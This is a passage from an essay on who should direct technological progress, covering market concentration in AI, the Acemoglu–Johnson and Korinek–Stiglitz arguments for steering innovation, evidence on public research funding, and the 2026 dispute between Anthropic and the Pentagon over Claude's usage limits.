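Even so, a buyer agrees only to her own purchase. Suppose 1,000 people in a town travel by bus, and 400 of them buy cars instead. The bus company loses 40% of its fares and cancels the evening service. None of the 1,000 agreed to the cancellation, and the 600 who still ride the bus can no longer take it home in the evening, even though they bought nothing new.

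In other cases the person affected isn't a customer. An employer buys software that screens job applications, and the applicants have to put up with it. The employer's willingness to pay shows that the software is useful to the employer, but not whether it treats applicants well.

Spending also gives rich people more say than poor people. In the 1990s the maker of eflornithine, a drug that cures a form of sleeping sickness, stopped producing it for that purpose because the patients, mostly poor people in rural Africa, could not pay enough. In 2000 other companies began selling the same compound in America as a cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair. Production for sleeping sickness resumed only after pressure from doctors and an agreement with the World Health Organization.

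Hayek answered complaints about unequal spending by describing the rich as scouts, in a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* that appeared separately as *The Common Sense of Progress* (Hayek, 1960). They bought cars, refrigerators and air travel when these were luxuries, and their money paid for the experiments that later made them cheap. Even a planned society, he argued, would have to appoint some people to try new things first. His account works well for goods that rich and poor people both want, such as refrigerators, but not for a sleeping sickness cure, because rich people rarely catch the disease and so don't pay for early versions of the cure.

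Hayek did not think that progress rests on consent. In the same chapter he says that individuals cannot choose whether to take part in it and that it forces many unwanted changes on them. His examples include the nomad who lost his pastures to enclosed fields. In the 1968 lecture he calls competition a kind of "impersonal coercion", since people who earn their living in a market must copy their rivals' improvements or lose their income. He defends all this by its results, and suspects that a majority, if asked about each change, would stop progress and then regret it. That may be true, but it justifies overriding people's wishes for their own good, and defenders of markets usually dislike such reasoning in governments.

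### When a few companies own the computers

These arguments all assume many independent decision-makers, and Hayek knew that markets don't always have them. In 1945 he called monopoly a "halfway house" between competition and central planning, in which organised industries do the planning, and remarked that few people like it when they see it.

How close AI has come to the halfway house depends on the measure. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A standard index of concentration sums the squares of market shares, and these three companies alone bring it to 2,770. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

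Kirzner's followers would read the same figures differently. Menlo estimates that two years earlier OpenAI had 50% of that market and Anthropic only 12%, so the leader's position had not been safe. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, written the week the statement came out in July 2026, joked that in two weeks opinion had moved from expecting Anthropic to own the future to expecting freely available models to win. Kirzner argues, in a passage quoted in Mises Wire's *Austrians vs. Neoclassicists on Monopolies*, that a sole producer is a monopolist only if its exclusive control of a necessary input keeps others out. Boettke likewise holds that the legal conditions of entry matter more than firm size.

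By these tests AI is competitive. No law stops a two-person firm from training a rival to Claude, and no single developer owns all the chips. But very few firms can afford to compete. Cochrane said in 2026 that AI companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in models and data centres, and gave the example of a company that puts $100 billion into a model with a "half-life" of about six months. On those figures the model is worth about $6 billion after two years. Challengers benefit because leads don't last, but a challenger needs $100 billion to catch up and must soon find a similar sum again.

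Companies that can't build their own data centres have to rent computing power, often from a competitor. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which own stakes in it and also sell their own models. A less favoured start-up would need one of a few large companies to agree to supply it before it could put its proposal to customers. The market is therefore far from one that "nobody directs", although these companies don't have exclusive control in Kirzner's sense.

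Boettke's own example shows that a legal right to enter a market may not be enough to keep it competitive. He asks how monopolistic Microsoft could have been when people could use its browser to download a competitor's. In 2001 an American appeals court found that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by obstructing the distribution of Netscape's rival browser.

Defenders of markets worry more about companies that get help from the state. Hayek warned in 1960 that if those who rise first use political power to keep others down, their society would be no better than one that lets nobody get ahead. Cochrane suspects that some AI companies welcome regulation because they have spent so much and want protection from newcomers. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* gives the example of the European Union's data protection law, which was meant to protect consumers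 but increased market concentration.

This is a good reason to distrust rules that the largest AI companies ask for. But repealing every such rule would not make a data centre affordable. Someone who takes Hayek's argument seriously would want many more people to have the means to try things. In AI, that probably requires using competition law or public funding to open up access to computing power, and either policy would change who gets to build what.

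## The case for steering markets by public policy

Cheaper access to computing power would let more companies build AI, but they would still build whatever was most profitable. Economists who favour steering think the most profitable technology is often not the most beneficial, and that governments can narrow the gap while leaving the inventing to firms. Their best-known case is *Power and Progress* (2023), in which Daron Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson retell a thousand years of technology as a struggle over who decides what it is for.

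### Who sets the vision

A new technology can usually develop in several ways, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the outcome depends on what influential people want from it and whom they can convince. In a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, they write that "A few individuals, one way or the other, can tip the balance." One of their main examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal. His success there helped him raise money in the 1880s for a canal in Panama, which he insisted on digging at sea level, without locks, as he had in Egypt. Thousands of labourers died and the company collapsed. Before the digging began, Lesseps looked much like Thiel's ideal founder, who sees a truth that most people reject.

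They also deny that workers gain automatically when output per worker rises. Suppose ten bakers make 1,000 loaves a day, and a new machine lets two people make the same number. Output per worker goes from 100 loaves to 500, but the owner won't hire a third person, who would add nothing to output. Hiring and wages depend on what one more worker would add, which can fall even as output per worker rises. A machine that let bakers make something new could instead increase what one more worker would add.

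Even then, workers need enough bargaining power to get a share of the gains. Farming and building improved in medieval England, but peasants were no richer in 1300 than in 1100, according to *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (MIT News, 2023). So Acemoglu and Johnson want technology that creates new tasks for people, and they want unions, voters and regulators strong enough to demand it.

Reviewers found a lot wrong with the book's history. Smith (2024), in *Book review*, pointed out that it lists Fritz Haber's artificial fertiliser among inventions that "brought nothing like shared prosperity" because Haber also worked on chemical weapons. About half the people alive today depend on that fertiliser for food. Smith added that the textile machines which supposedly impoverished English workers later spread to China and Bangladesh, where incomes rose quickly. China bans independent trade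 unions, so bargaining power doesn't obviously explain the difference. For England, he prefers the simpler explanation that wages grew slowly because productivity did. He cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's estimates that output per worker rose by about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real wages by about 12%.

Smith's objection about Panama is weaker. He says the canal made Panama much richer than its neighbours, but the American government finished that canal, with locks, in 1914, after Lesseps's version had failed.

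Smith also objected to treating persuasion as a form of power. He thought that technology enthusiasts who won an open argument did nothing comparable to keeping slaves. Henry Farrell, a political scientist, defended the book in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon* (2024). *Power, Persuasion, and Influence in The Valley* (2024) quotes a passage in which he answers that some kinds of people are systematically more likely to get a hearing, and that we can reasonably call this advantage power. That seems right, but founders are not the only people who have this advantage. In *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, Barthold (2023) noted that the book's authors are themselves "two elites", and that the press and campaign groups had been attacking technology companies for years.

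Daniel Sarewitz (2024), in *Economists Being Economists*, criticised the book from the other side. In his view, companies adopt worker-friendly technology when strong unions or labour shortages force them to, so what matters is workers' power, and talk of "choosing" technology is empty. But workers' power can also give employers a reason to automate. Acemoglu's own *Distorted Innovation* reviews research in which higher wages for low-skilled workers led to more automation patents, while German reforms that weakened workers' protection were associated with fewer. Higher wages may therefore push technology in the direction both men dislike, unless workers also get a say in which machines their employers buy.

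Smith's most damaging complaint is that he found no case in the book of a government or union pushing a company onto a different technological path to benefit workers. Acemoglu and Johnson write of a "menu of technologies", but Smith saw no evidence that such a menu exists.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) comes closer to an example with a 2009 American law that rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all of them in under a decade. The law clearly changed which technology hospitals used, though many doctors would doubt that the change was for their benefit. The better evidence on invention, as opposed to adoption, comes from cars. *Distorted Innovation* cites a study in which higher fuel prices led companies to patent more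 clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies therefore have a choice of which engine technologies to develop, but nobody has yet shown that they have a similar choice between technologies with different effects on jobs.

### When profit ranks projects wrongly

The rest of the case depends on capture shares, not on the evidence about medieval peasants. A capture share is the fraction of a technology's social value that the company making it keeps. These shares can differ so much between kinds of technology that a company makes a supplement instead of an antibiotic that would be worth more to society.

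Suppose two projects cost the same. Project A is worth 100 to society and yields the innovator 2, while project B is worth 40 and yields her 4. She captures 2% of A's value and 10% of B's, so she chooses B and society loses 60. If she captured the same share of each, she would choose A.

Unequal shares cause a mistake only when they differ enough to outweigh the difference in value. A is worth 2.5 times as much as B, so B is more profitable only when its capture share is more than 2.5 times A's. In the example it is five times as large.

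General support for research won't fix the problem. A tax credit that doubles the profit on every innovation raises A's yield to 4 and B's to 8, so the innovator still picks B. To change her choice, a government has to treat the two projects differently, for instance by adding slightly more than 2 to the reward for A alone. That is a small expense compared with the 60 at stake, but officials have to know which project is A.

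### How a bias in profit becomes a bias in research

*Distorted Innovation* extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Acemoglu's model has two technologies that can partly replace each other, such as cures for a disease and ways to prevent it. The number of scientists is fixed, so only the direction of their work can change. Each scientist works on the technology she expects to be more profitable. Profit depends on market size, the cost of materials and the markup.

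Two effects then work in opposite directions. When cures advance further than prevention, they become cheaper, which makes the next cure less profitable and leads some scientists to return to prevention. But path dependence also makes the next cure easier to invent, which keeps scientists working on cures. The economy settles into a stable mix of the two if the price effect is stronger. If path dependence is stronger, research almost always ends up in a single technology, possibly the worse one.

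Acemoglu compares the stable mix with the one that a benevolent planner would choose if she could reassign scientists but could not change prices. We can rearrange his result to show how many times too high the market's ratio of cures to prevention is:

bias = (*m*₂ ÷ *m*₁) × (1 − *h*₁) ÷ (1 − *h*₂)

excess = bias raised to the power *s* ÷ (1 − *d* × *s*)

Here 1 stands for prevention and 2 for cures. The variable *m* is profit per dollar of sales, *h* is the harm to outsiders as a fraction of what the technology adds to output, *s* is the ease of substituting between the two technologies, and *d* is the strength of path dependence.

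Suppose cures sell for 60% more than they cost to make and preventive products for 20% more. Profit per dollar of sales is then 37.5 cents for cures and about 16.7 cents for prevention, a ratio of 2.25. With no harm to others, *s* equal to 1 and no path dependence, the market's ratio of cures to prevention is 2.25 times too high. If *d* is 0.5, it is about five times too high. In this model, path dependence amplifies any bias from profit but creates none of its own. These numbers are illustrative, but Acemoglu's estimates from real data also suggest large distortions in energy, health care and automation.

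He lists five sources of distortion. Externalities are the most familiar, such as carbon emissions that the makers of petrol engines don't pay for. Markups also differ between technologies. He gives the example of Yervoy, a late-stage melanoma treatment that its maker sold at $120,000 for four doses and that extended life by about four months. Researchers follow fashions, and he suspects that those in AI get more prestige from matching human performance than from building tools that help people. Some technologies widen inequality, which sellers have no reason to take into account. Finally, firms may fail to coordinate and all stay with an inferior technology because the others do.

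Acemoglu builds his case on externalities and markups. Economists can in principle measure both, and a government that corrects them doesn't have to guess which invention will succeed. A carbon tax, for example, makes batteries, hydrogen and every other low-carbon technology more attractive. Acemoglu doesn't think the tax is enough by itself, because scientists would still find it easier to build on the larger stock of knowledge about fossil fuels. He would add research subsidies for clean technology, which would require officials to decide what counts as clean.

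His choice leaves *Power and Progress* somewhat open to criticism. The book is mostly about vision, which is in the same category as researchers' fashions, and Acemoglu admits in the paper that it is hard to tell objectively whether an enthusiasm is a fad. His more measurable argument against automation is about wages. Suppose a firm pays a worker $30 an hour, but the best alternative use of her time is worth only $20. A machine that does her job for $25 an hour saves the firm $5 an hour but costs society $5 an hour, because it uses $25 of resources to free $20 of labour. The argument is sound, but it applies only where wages are well above the value of what workers would otherwise do.

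### Why not just redistribute?

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) concludes that steering technology is more valuable the less efficient the safety net is. Many economists would say that if a technology makes some people rich and others poor, the government should allow it and then tax the winners. The paper finds that whether this is the right answer depends on how well the government can do it. Anton Korinek helped to organise the July 2026 statement, and Joseph Stiglitz, of Columbia University, is a Nobel laureate.

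A simple model in Korinek and Stiglitz's 2021 draft shows how limiting automation can raise workers' income even though it lowers output. Machines do some of an economy's tasks and workers do the rest, and the machines' owners receive a share of income equal to the share of tasks that machines do. Suppose output is highest, at 100, when machines do 40% of the tasks. Owners then get 40 and workers get 60. If the government holds automation to 30%, output falls to 97.9, but workers get 70% of it, or 68.5, which is 8.5 more than before. Owners get 29.4, a loss of 10.6.

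The government could instead leave automation alone and tax the owners to pay workers the same 8.5. If the transfer cost nothing, the owners would lose only 8.5, so the tax would be better than steering. But if more than about 20% of the money were lost to administration, avoidance or weaker incentives, steering would be the cheaper way to help workers. Small amounts of steering are especially cheap, since cutting automation from 40% to 39% lowers output by only about 0.02%. A government with an imperfect tax system should therefore probably do some of both.

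How much a government should steer technology depends on its welfare weights, the relative importance it gives to different people's gains and losses. A government that valued every dollar equally, whoever received it, would not steer at all in this model.

Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that an innovation does more for workers if it complements their labour, labour receives a large share of the income from making the product, and the workers it helps are relatively poor. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek adds that it matters how much demand grows when the price falls. He contrasts self-driving cars, which could eliminate millions of jobs, with devices that guide less-skilled workers through complicated tasks.

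But technology that helps people work faster, such as an AI assistant, can still lower their pay. The 2021 draft gives the example of ride-hailing apps, which reduce the time drivers spend looking for passengers. Each driver can therefore supply more rides, and if demand doesn't grow as much, drivers earn less. If labour and machines complement each other, which Korinek and Stiglitz consider the more plausible case, a government that wants higher wages should favour making machines more productive at what they already do over making workers more productive.

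As AI improves and labour loses value, steering at first becomes more worthwhile, but Korinek and Stiglitz find a threshold beyond which its benefits decline and redistribution should take over. Steering helps workers by raising their wages. A 10% rise gives workers another 6% of national income if wages make up 60% of it, but only 0.5% if wages make up 5%. Past the threshold, governments would need ways to support people that don't depend on work, such as the universal income and public stakes in AI companies that Korinek suggests. Steering would still have a purpose, but it would aim more at people's well-being than at their productivity.

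In February 2026, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson described artificial general intelligence, by which they mean machines that exceed all human capabilities, as a distant goal. If they are wrong about that, much of their programme will soon be out of date, even if they are right about how markets choose technologies.

### What governments could do

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies, of which a change in the tax code would require the least from officials. American firms pay much heavier taxes when they hire people than when they invest in software to automate the same work. Equalizing these taxes would remove the bias toward automation without requiring anyone to judge particular products.

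Governments could also use their buying power. Public insurance pays 43% of America's $4.9 trillion annual health bill, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Officials could ask for AI that supports nurses and teachers. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, could pay for care that nurse practitioners deliver with the help of AI. The federal government spends close to $3 billion a year on AI research, and could spend more of that on studying how people and AI work well together. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer prizes for reaching a goal to detailed specifications, so that firms still compete over how to reach it.

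Several of their other proposals would shift power. They want stricter scrutiny of mergers, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and some legal protection for people whose work companies use to train it. They would also loosen licensing rules that stop a nurse from doing what better tools would let her do. Korinek and Stiglitz would add direct taxes and subsidies on technologies, and would have governments consider the effects on workers before funding research. They also appeal to founders, because they think many innovators want to help workers and may be the people best able to predict what their inventions will do. Smith denies this.

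Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that most of the nine policies don't obviously address a market failure. He also thinks the goal is confused, because the three MIT economists want AI to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Universal schooling made reading an ordinary skill, and nobody calls that anti-worker. The tax proposal withstands his criticisms better than the others because it removes a bias that governments created.

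*Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, objects more bluntly. It argues that much of the growth in living standards comes from doing old tasks with fewer people, as tractors allowed farms to do, and that governments should retrain workers instead of protecting their jobs. It cites official figures showing that about 66% of workers who had lost long-held jobs were employed again, which means about a third weren't. ITIF also exaggerates the disagreement, since Acemoglu and colleagues say that automation is not "intrinsically undesirable", and a government can both retrain people and even out its taxes.

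### If the steerers are captured or ignorant

Marcus Shera, in a review for the Independent Institute, argues that the thesis of *Power and Progress* undermines its remedy. If technology leaders are as persuasive as Acemoglu and Johnson believe, they will persuade officials too. Once a government rewards "labour-friendly" technology, the rewards will go to companies that can convince it that their products qualify, which will be easier for a large AI company with lobbyists than for a start-up.

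Acemoglu and Johnson argue that regulators should listen to many groups so that no single vision dominates. Shera doubts that so many competing voices will produce sensible policy. The choice of policy instrument probably matters more than which groups regulators listen to. A tax rate that applies to every firm is harder to manipulate than grants that officials award case by case, although lobbyists have won many tax exemptions. Prizes keep firms competing only if the government lets the losers fail, and Acemoglu and colleagues are unsure whether it would be politically possible in the United States to let many publicly funded companies fail.

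Officials' ignorance of how a technology will eventually be used is harder to design around. Shera points out that computers made clerical and scientific workers more productive for decades and then led to AI, which may replace them. An official who subsidised computing in 1970 to help office workers would have succeeded for years, but would also have helped to create AI. Barthold asks how developers could have produced the software behind Airbnb, which the book praises, without also making possible the Kronos staff-scheduling software it condemns. Acemoglu and Johnson concede in the book that taxes on automation are not yet practical, because automation is so hard to distinguish from other uses of digital technology.

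Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar admission in their 2026 paper. They compare an AI assistant that reminds cleaners of tasks and shows them how to remove stains with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what their designers intended. They cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too. In cases like this, steering research would achieve little, and rules about how employers may use the software would matter much more.

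Smith would rather subsidise wages, funded by taxes on capital income. A company that found a way to employ people productively would then benefit even if nobody had predicted it. If inventors can foresee how their work will affect jobs, the subsidy gives them a reason to favour technologies that need people. If they can't, it still raises workers' incomes. Smith presents this as an alternative to steering, but a subsidy that changes what inventors find profitable is steering in the usual sense. It is also close to the lower labour taxes that Acemoglu, Korinek and Stiglitz want, so the two sides are closer to agreeing on taxes than on any policy that needs a committee to judge inventions.

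## The case for the state as investor, and its record

Most plans for steering technology leave firms to do the inventing while governments adjust the rewards. Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments already do more than this, and that public agencies took the early risks behind many technologies that founders later became famous for selling. Her best-known example is the iPhone. The American military paid for the early internet and for GPS, a Pentagon research programme led to the voice assistant Siri, and public grants supported research behind the touchscreen. In her account, Apple's achievement was to combine these technologies well.

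Mazzucato's explanation is that a venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, so it prefers technologies that are already close to becoming products. The Pentagon, by contrast, began GPS in 1973 and did not have the full system working until 1995. She concludes that the state should do more than repair market failures. It should choose ambitious goals, which she calls missions, pay for several ways of reaching them, and own part of whatever succeeds.

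The government's loan to Tesla shows why the state might want to own part of the companies it funds. In 2010 Tesla borrowed $465 million from the Department of Energy, which also got the right to buy about 3 million Tesla shares cheaply if the company was slow to repay. Tesla repaid early, in 2013, so the right lapsed and the government earned only interest. At the share price on the day of repayment, the right would have been worth roughly $250 million. That is about half of what the department lost on Solyndra, a solar company that failed in 2011 after receiving a government-backed loan.

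The public already benefits from companies without owning shares in them, though. Companies pay taxes, and if Nordhaus is right that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, almost all of that value goes to other people. Owning shares would also give the government a reason to protect the companies it invests in. An article in The Wire China raises the worry that public stakes could create AI companies that are "too big to fail".

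### Is paying for research the same as directing it?

Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian, and Alberto Mingardi, who runs a free-market think tank in Milan, reject the whole account in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They credit modern prosperity to a change in how people in northwestern Europe talked and thought between 1517 and 1789, which freed ordinary people to try things. On the iPhone, they reply that funding an input is not the same as directing the result. A government that builds a road has not designed the delivery company that uses it. Mingardi had already objected in *A Critique of Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* that Mazzucato counts the unintended consequences of government action as industrial policy.

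This is a good objection to her claims about the internet. The officials who funded its forerunner in the 1960s wanted to let researchers share computers, and none of them was planning for uses such as online shopping. The objection is weaker for GPS, because the military wanted satellite navigation, paid to develop it, and succeeded, even though nobody in 1973 was thinking about uses such as finding a restaurant with a phone.

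We also can't learn how often the state succeeds from a list of its successes. The British and French governments paid for Concorde, and only 14 of the aircraft ever carried passengers commercially. Mazzucato answers that most venture investments fail too, and that we should judge the state on its whole portfolio. That is fair, but somebody has to count the whole portfolio, and her book mostly describes successes.

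Arthur Diamond, another critic, doubts that officials can pick well at all. According to the IMF's *Taking on the critics* (2020), a profile of Mazzucato, he thinks breakthroughs come from people who are immersed in a subject and can follow hunches, and that government decision-makers can't do this.

These critics object to different things. A state can fund research and let scientists decide what to study. It can choose a goal, such as a malaria vaccine, and pay people who have promising ways of reaching it. Or it can choose the project, by specifying the vaccine's design and hiring a laboratory to make it. McCloskey and Mingardi's point about inputs applies best to a state that only funds research, and Diamond's applies best to one that chooses projects. The evidence also differs for each of these three roles.

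### What public research money produces

The evidence for public funding is strong. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They needed differences in funding that were unrelated to scientific promise. Money tends to go where discoveries already look likely, so simply comparing well-funded diseases with neglected ones would prove little.

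Azoulay and colleagues used the fact that the amount of NIH-funded research on a disease depends partly on luck. A committee covering one scientific field, such as cell biology, ranks each application against others in that field. But the money comes from institutes that mostly cover particular diseases, each with its own budget. So one of two equally good applications may be funded and the other rejected because of who else applied that year, and one disease can end up with more research than another. An extra $10 million in grants led to about 2.7 more patents held by drug and biotechnology companies.

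Many patented compounds never become medicines, but the result does support Mazzucato's claim that companies build on publicly funded research. It also supports her critics, because around half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. If officials increased the budget for diabetes research, they would get more private innovation, but much of it would be for other diseases.

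A government can have more influence over the direction of technology when it knows what it wants and spends a lot at once. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, on subjects such as radar and the mass production of penicillin. Gross and Sampat (2023) found in *America, Jump-Started* that patenting in the places and technologies that got the money pulled ahead of patenting elsewhere and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s, and that new high-tech firms and jobs followed. American invention as a whole shifted toward the technologies the office had funded.

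This is path dependence that a government started deliberately. Gross and Sampat attribute its persistence mainly to inventors and firms gathering in the same places, although the military also kept buying from many of those places during the Cold War. Expecting the same from an ordinary research programme would be risky, because the wartime office had a goal that nearly everyone shared, a customer waiting for the results, and a large share of the country's best scientists willing to drop their own work.

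In peacetime, scientists are harder to redirect to new subjects. Most NIH grants pay for ideas that scientists propose themselves, but the agency sometimes offers money for research on a particular subject. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) compared these announcements with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied. Scientists were less likely to apply the further the subject was from their past work, and it took a great deal of extra money to attract those whose work was even slightly further away.

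An agency that offers money for antibiotics will mostly hear from people who already study bacteria. Acemoglu's model of distorted innovation assumes that scientists work on whatever they expect to be most profitable, but Myers's results suggest that real scientists switch topics much less readily. A research subsidy may therefore change the direction of technology more slowly than the model implies. A government that can wait might do better to fund doctoral students, who have not specialised yet. But the targeted grants Myers studied seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

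### Who should propose the projects?

The best evidence on choosing projects comes from Small Business Innovation Research, an American programme that gives research grants to small firms and that Mazzucato's book praises. Officials usually specify what they want, often in great detail. In one competition, the Air Force asked for an "Affordable, Durable, Electrically Conductive Coating" to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 it added "Open" competitions alongside these "Conventional" ones, letting firms propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

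*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of competition. One of the four researchers worked for the Air Force. In both, three evaluators scored each proposal separately, and firms whose scores ranked above a cutoff received grants. Firms just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, so if their outcomes later differ, the grant is probably the reason. The main comparison covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these grants before. The researchers followed them until early 2023.

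| Outcome | Average among the firms | Effect of winning an Open grant |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant programme | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | about 7% | +12 points |
| At least one patent | about 11% | +8.9 points |
| A highly original patent | about 4% | +7 points |

Winning a Conventional grant had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it did raise a firm's chance of winning another grant from the same programme. Howell and colleagues consider this a fault, because the programme is supposed to bring in new suppliers and new technology, but it was encouraging firms to rely on grants.

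The freedom to choose what to propose seems to matter in itself, whether or not Open competitions also attracted better firms. Firms that had previously applied to Conventional competitions also benefited from Open grants, and Conventional grants did lead to more patenting when the official topic was vague. Open competitions did attract younger firms, many of them from places like Silicon Valley. The drone and weapons company Anduril, founded in 2017, got its first government contract through an Open competition and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023.

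The Conventional winners were no more likely to sell their technology to the military either, even though the military had written the specifications. Sales to the military are a useful check because venture capital and patents may favour Open. A substitute for silver paint might be just what a maintenance crew needs and still not attract investors.

This evidence doesn't show that the state should stay out, because the Air Force still paid for the research, judged the proposals and was the likely customer. The only change was that it stopped telling firms what to invent. That fits Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge fairly well, since firms knew about technologies that the Air Force didn't. This approach probably works best where civilian companies are already developing useful technology, as in software and drones. No company is developing nuclear submarines for the private market,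 so the navy will have to keep specifying its own.

China's governments have gone further by acting as venture capitalists. Their funds invested $912 billion over about a decade, with a strong emphasis on AI, according to City AM's *Why doesn't the UK government run its own venture capital funds*. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, compared these funds with private ones. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal regions, whereas government funds are spread around the country and often belong to local governments. The government funds chose AI firms that looked weaker at the time, but those firms then grew faster than the ones private funds chose.

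Private investors also tended to follow the government's lead. Of the AI firms that received both kinds of money, 71% got the government's first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI. The pattern was strongest when a fund from the firm's home town had backed a weak-looking firm, perhaps because local officials know things about the company that investors elsewhere don't.

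The comparison can't establish that Chinese officials pick better than private investors. Weak firms have more room to grow, so a firm that goes from 2 software products to 6 has a higher growth rate than one that goes from 20 to 40, even though it added far fewer products. The comparison also has no cutoff like the Air Force's to separate the effect of the money from the quality of the firms, and private investors may follow a government fund because they expect the government to keep helping. According to SCCEI's summary, it is also unclear whether the results justify the cost. Critics of state investment point to the waste and corruption in China's earlier semiconductor funds, though The Wire China's article argues that the country has since changed its approach.

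### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Funding agencies influence what people build, but they have less control over what happens to a technology once it exists. The American government and Anthropic fought over this in 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets by itself. That autumn the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy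 could sabotage military systems, or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the two restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and that it could choose another supplier. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, arguing that today's AI is not reliable enough and might kill the wrong people. He also argued that surveillance law is out of date, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

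The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anderson Cooper had raised the same issue on *60 Minutes*.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that an army can't easily fight with tools whose makers each forbid different uses. According to Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call to ask for an exception, which a commander would not want to do in an emergency. It is also odd for a company to forbid an elected government a use that the law allows.

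Still, Hegseth's claim that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations is hard to reconcile with his telling the company in person that he had many other suppliers. A company that the Pentagon can replace has no veto, though it would come closer to having one if its model were far better than the rest or if every leading company adopted the same limits. "All lawful uses" is also less democratic than it sounds when Congress has not yet considered a use, because officials then largely decide for themselves what is allowed. Amodei seems to see the weakness in his own position too, since Fortune (2026) reports that he called it untenable in the long run for a private company to decide such things and wanted Congress to set the limits.

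The courts have disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, so its case depended on whether it trusted Anthropic. Lin noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation and told the company "we are very close here".

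On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its stated limits is not the kind of danger Congress had in mind.

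Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeal decision. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they probably would rehear it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work off Claude by that month.

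Neither side disputed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Judge Lin objected to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from everyone else who does business with the military. The dispute complicates Mazzucato's proposal that the state should own part of what it pays for. Shares in an AI company might bring the public some of the profit, but they would also give officials one more way to pressure a founder who disagrees with them.

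## The case for decision by citizens

When Hegseth complained about "unelected tech executives", he meant that the president should decide instead. But nobody had asked voters about autonomous weapons or the surveillance of their movements. Some people think an election every few years gives citizens too little say over a technology that will change how they all live. They argue that citizens have a right to more say, even if founders would choose better. Others add that citizens would choose well.

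### When a technology works like a law

The American political theorist Langdon Winner supplied the main premise of the argument from legitimacy. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he described innovations as "similar to legislative acts" because they set a framework that people live within for generations.

One of his examples is a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California began developing in the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by about $5 to $7 a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody planned these effects, but a law that produced them would have needed a vote.

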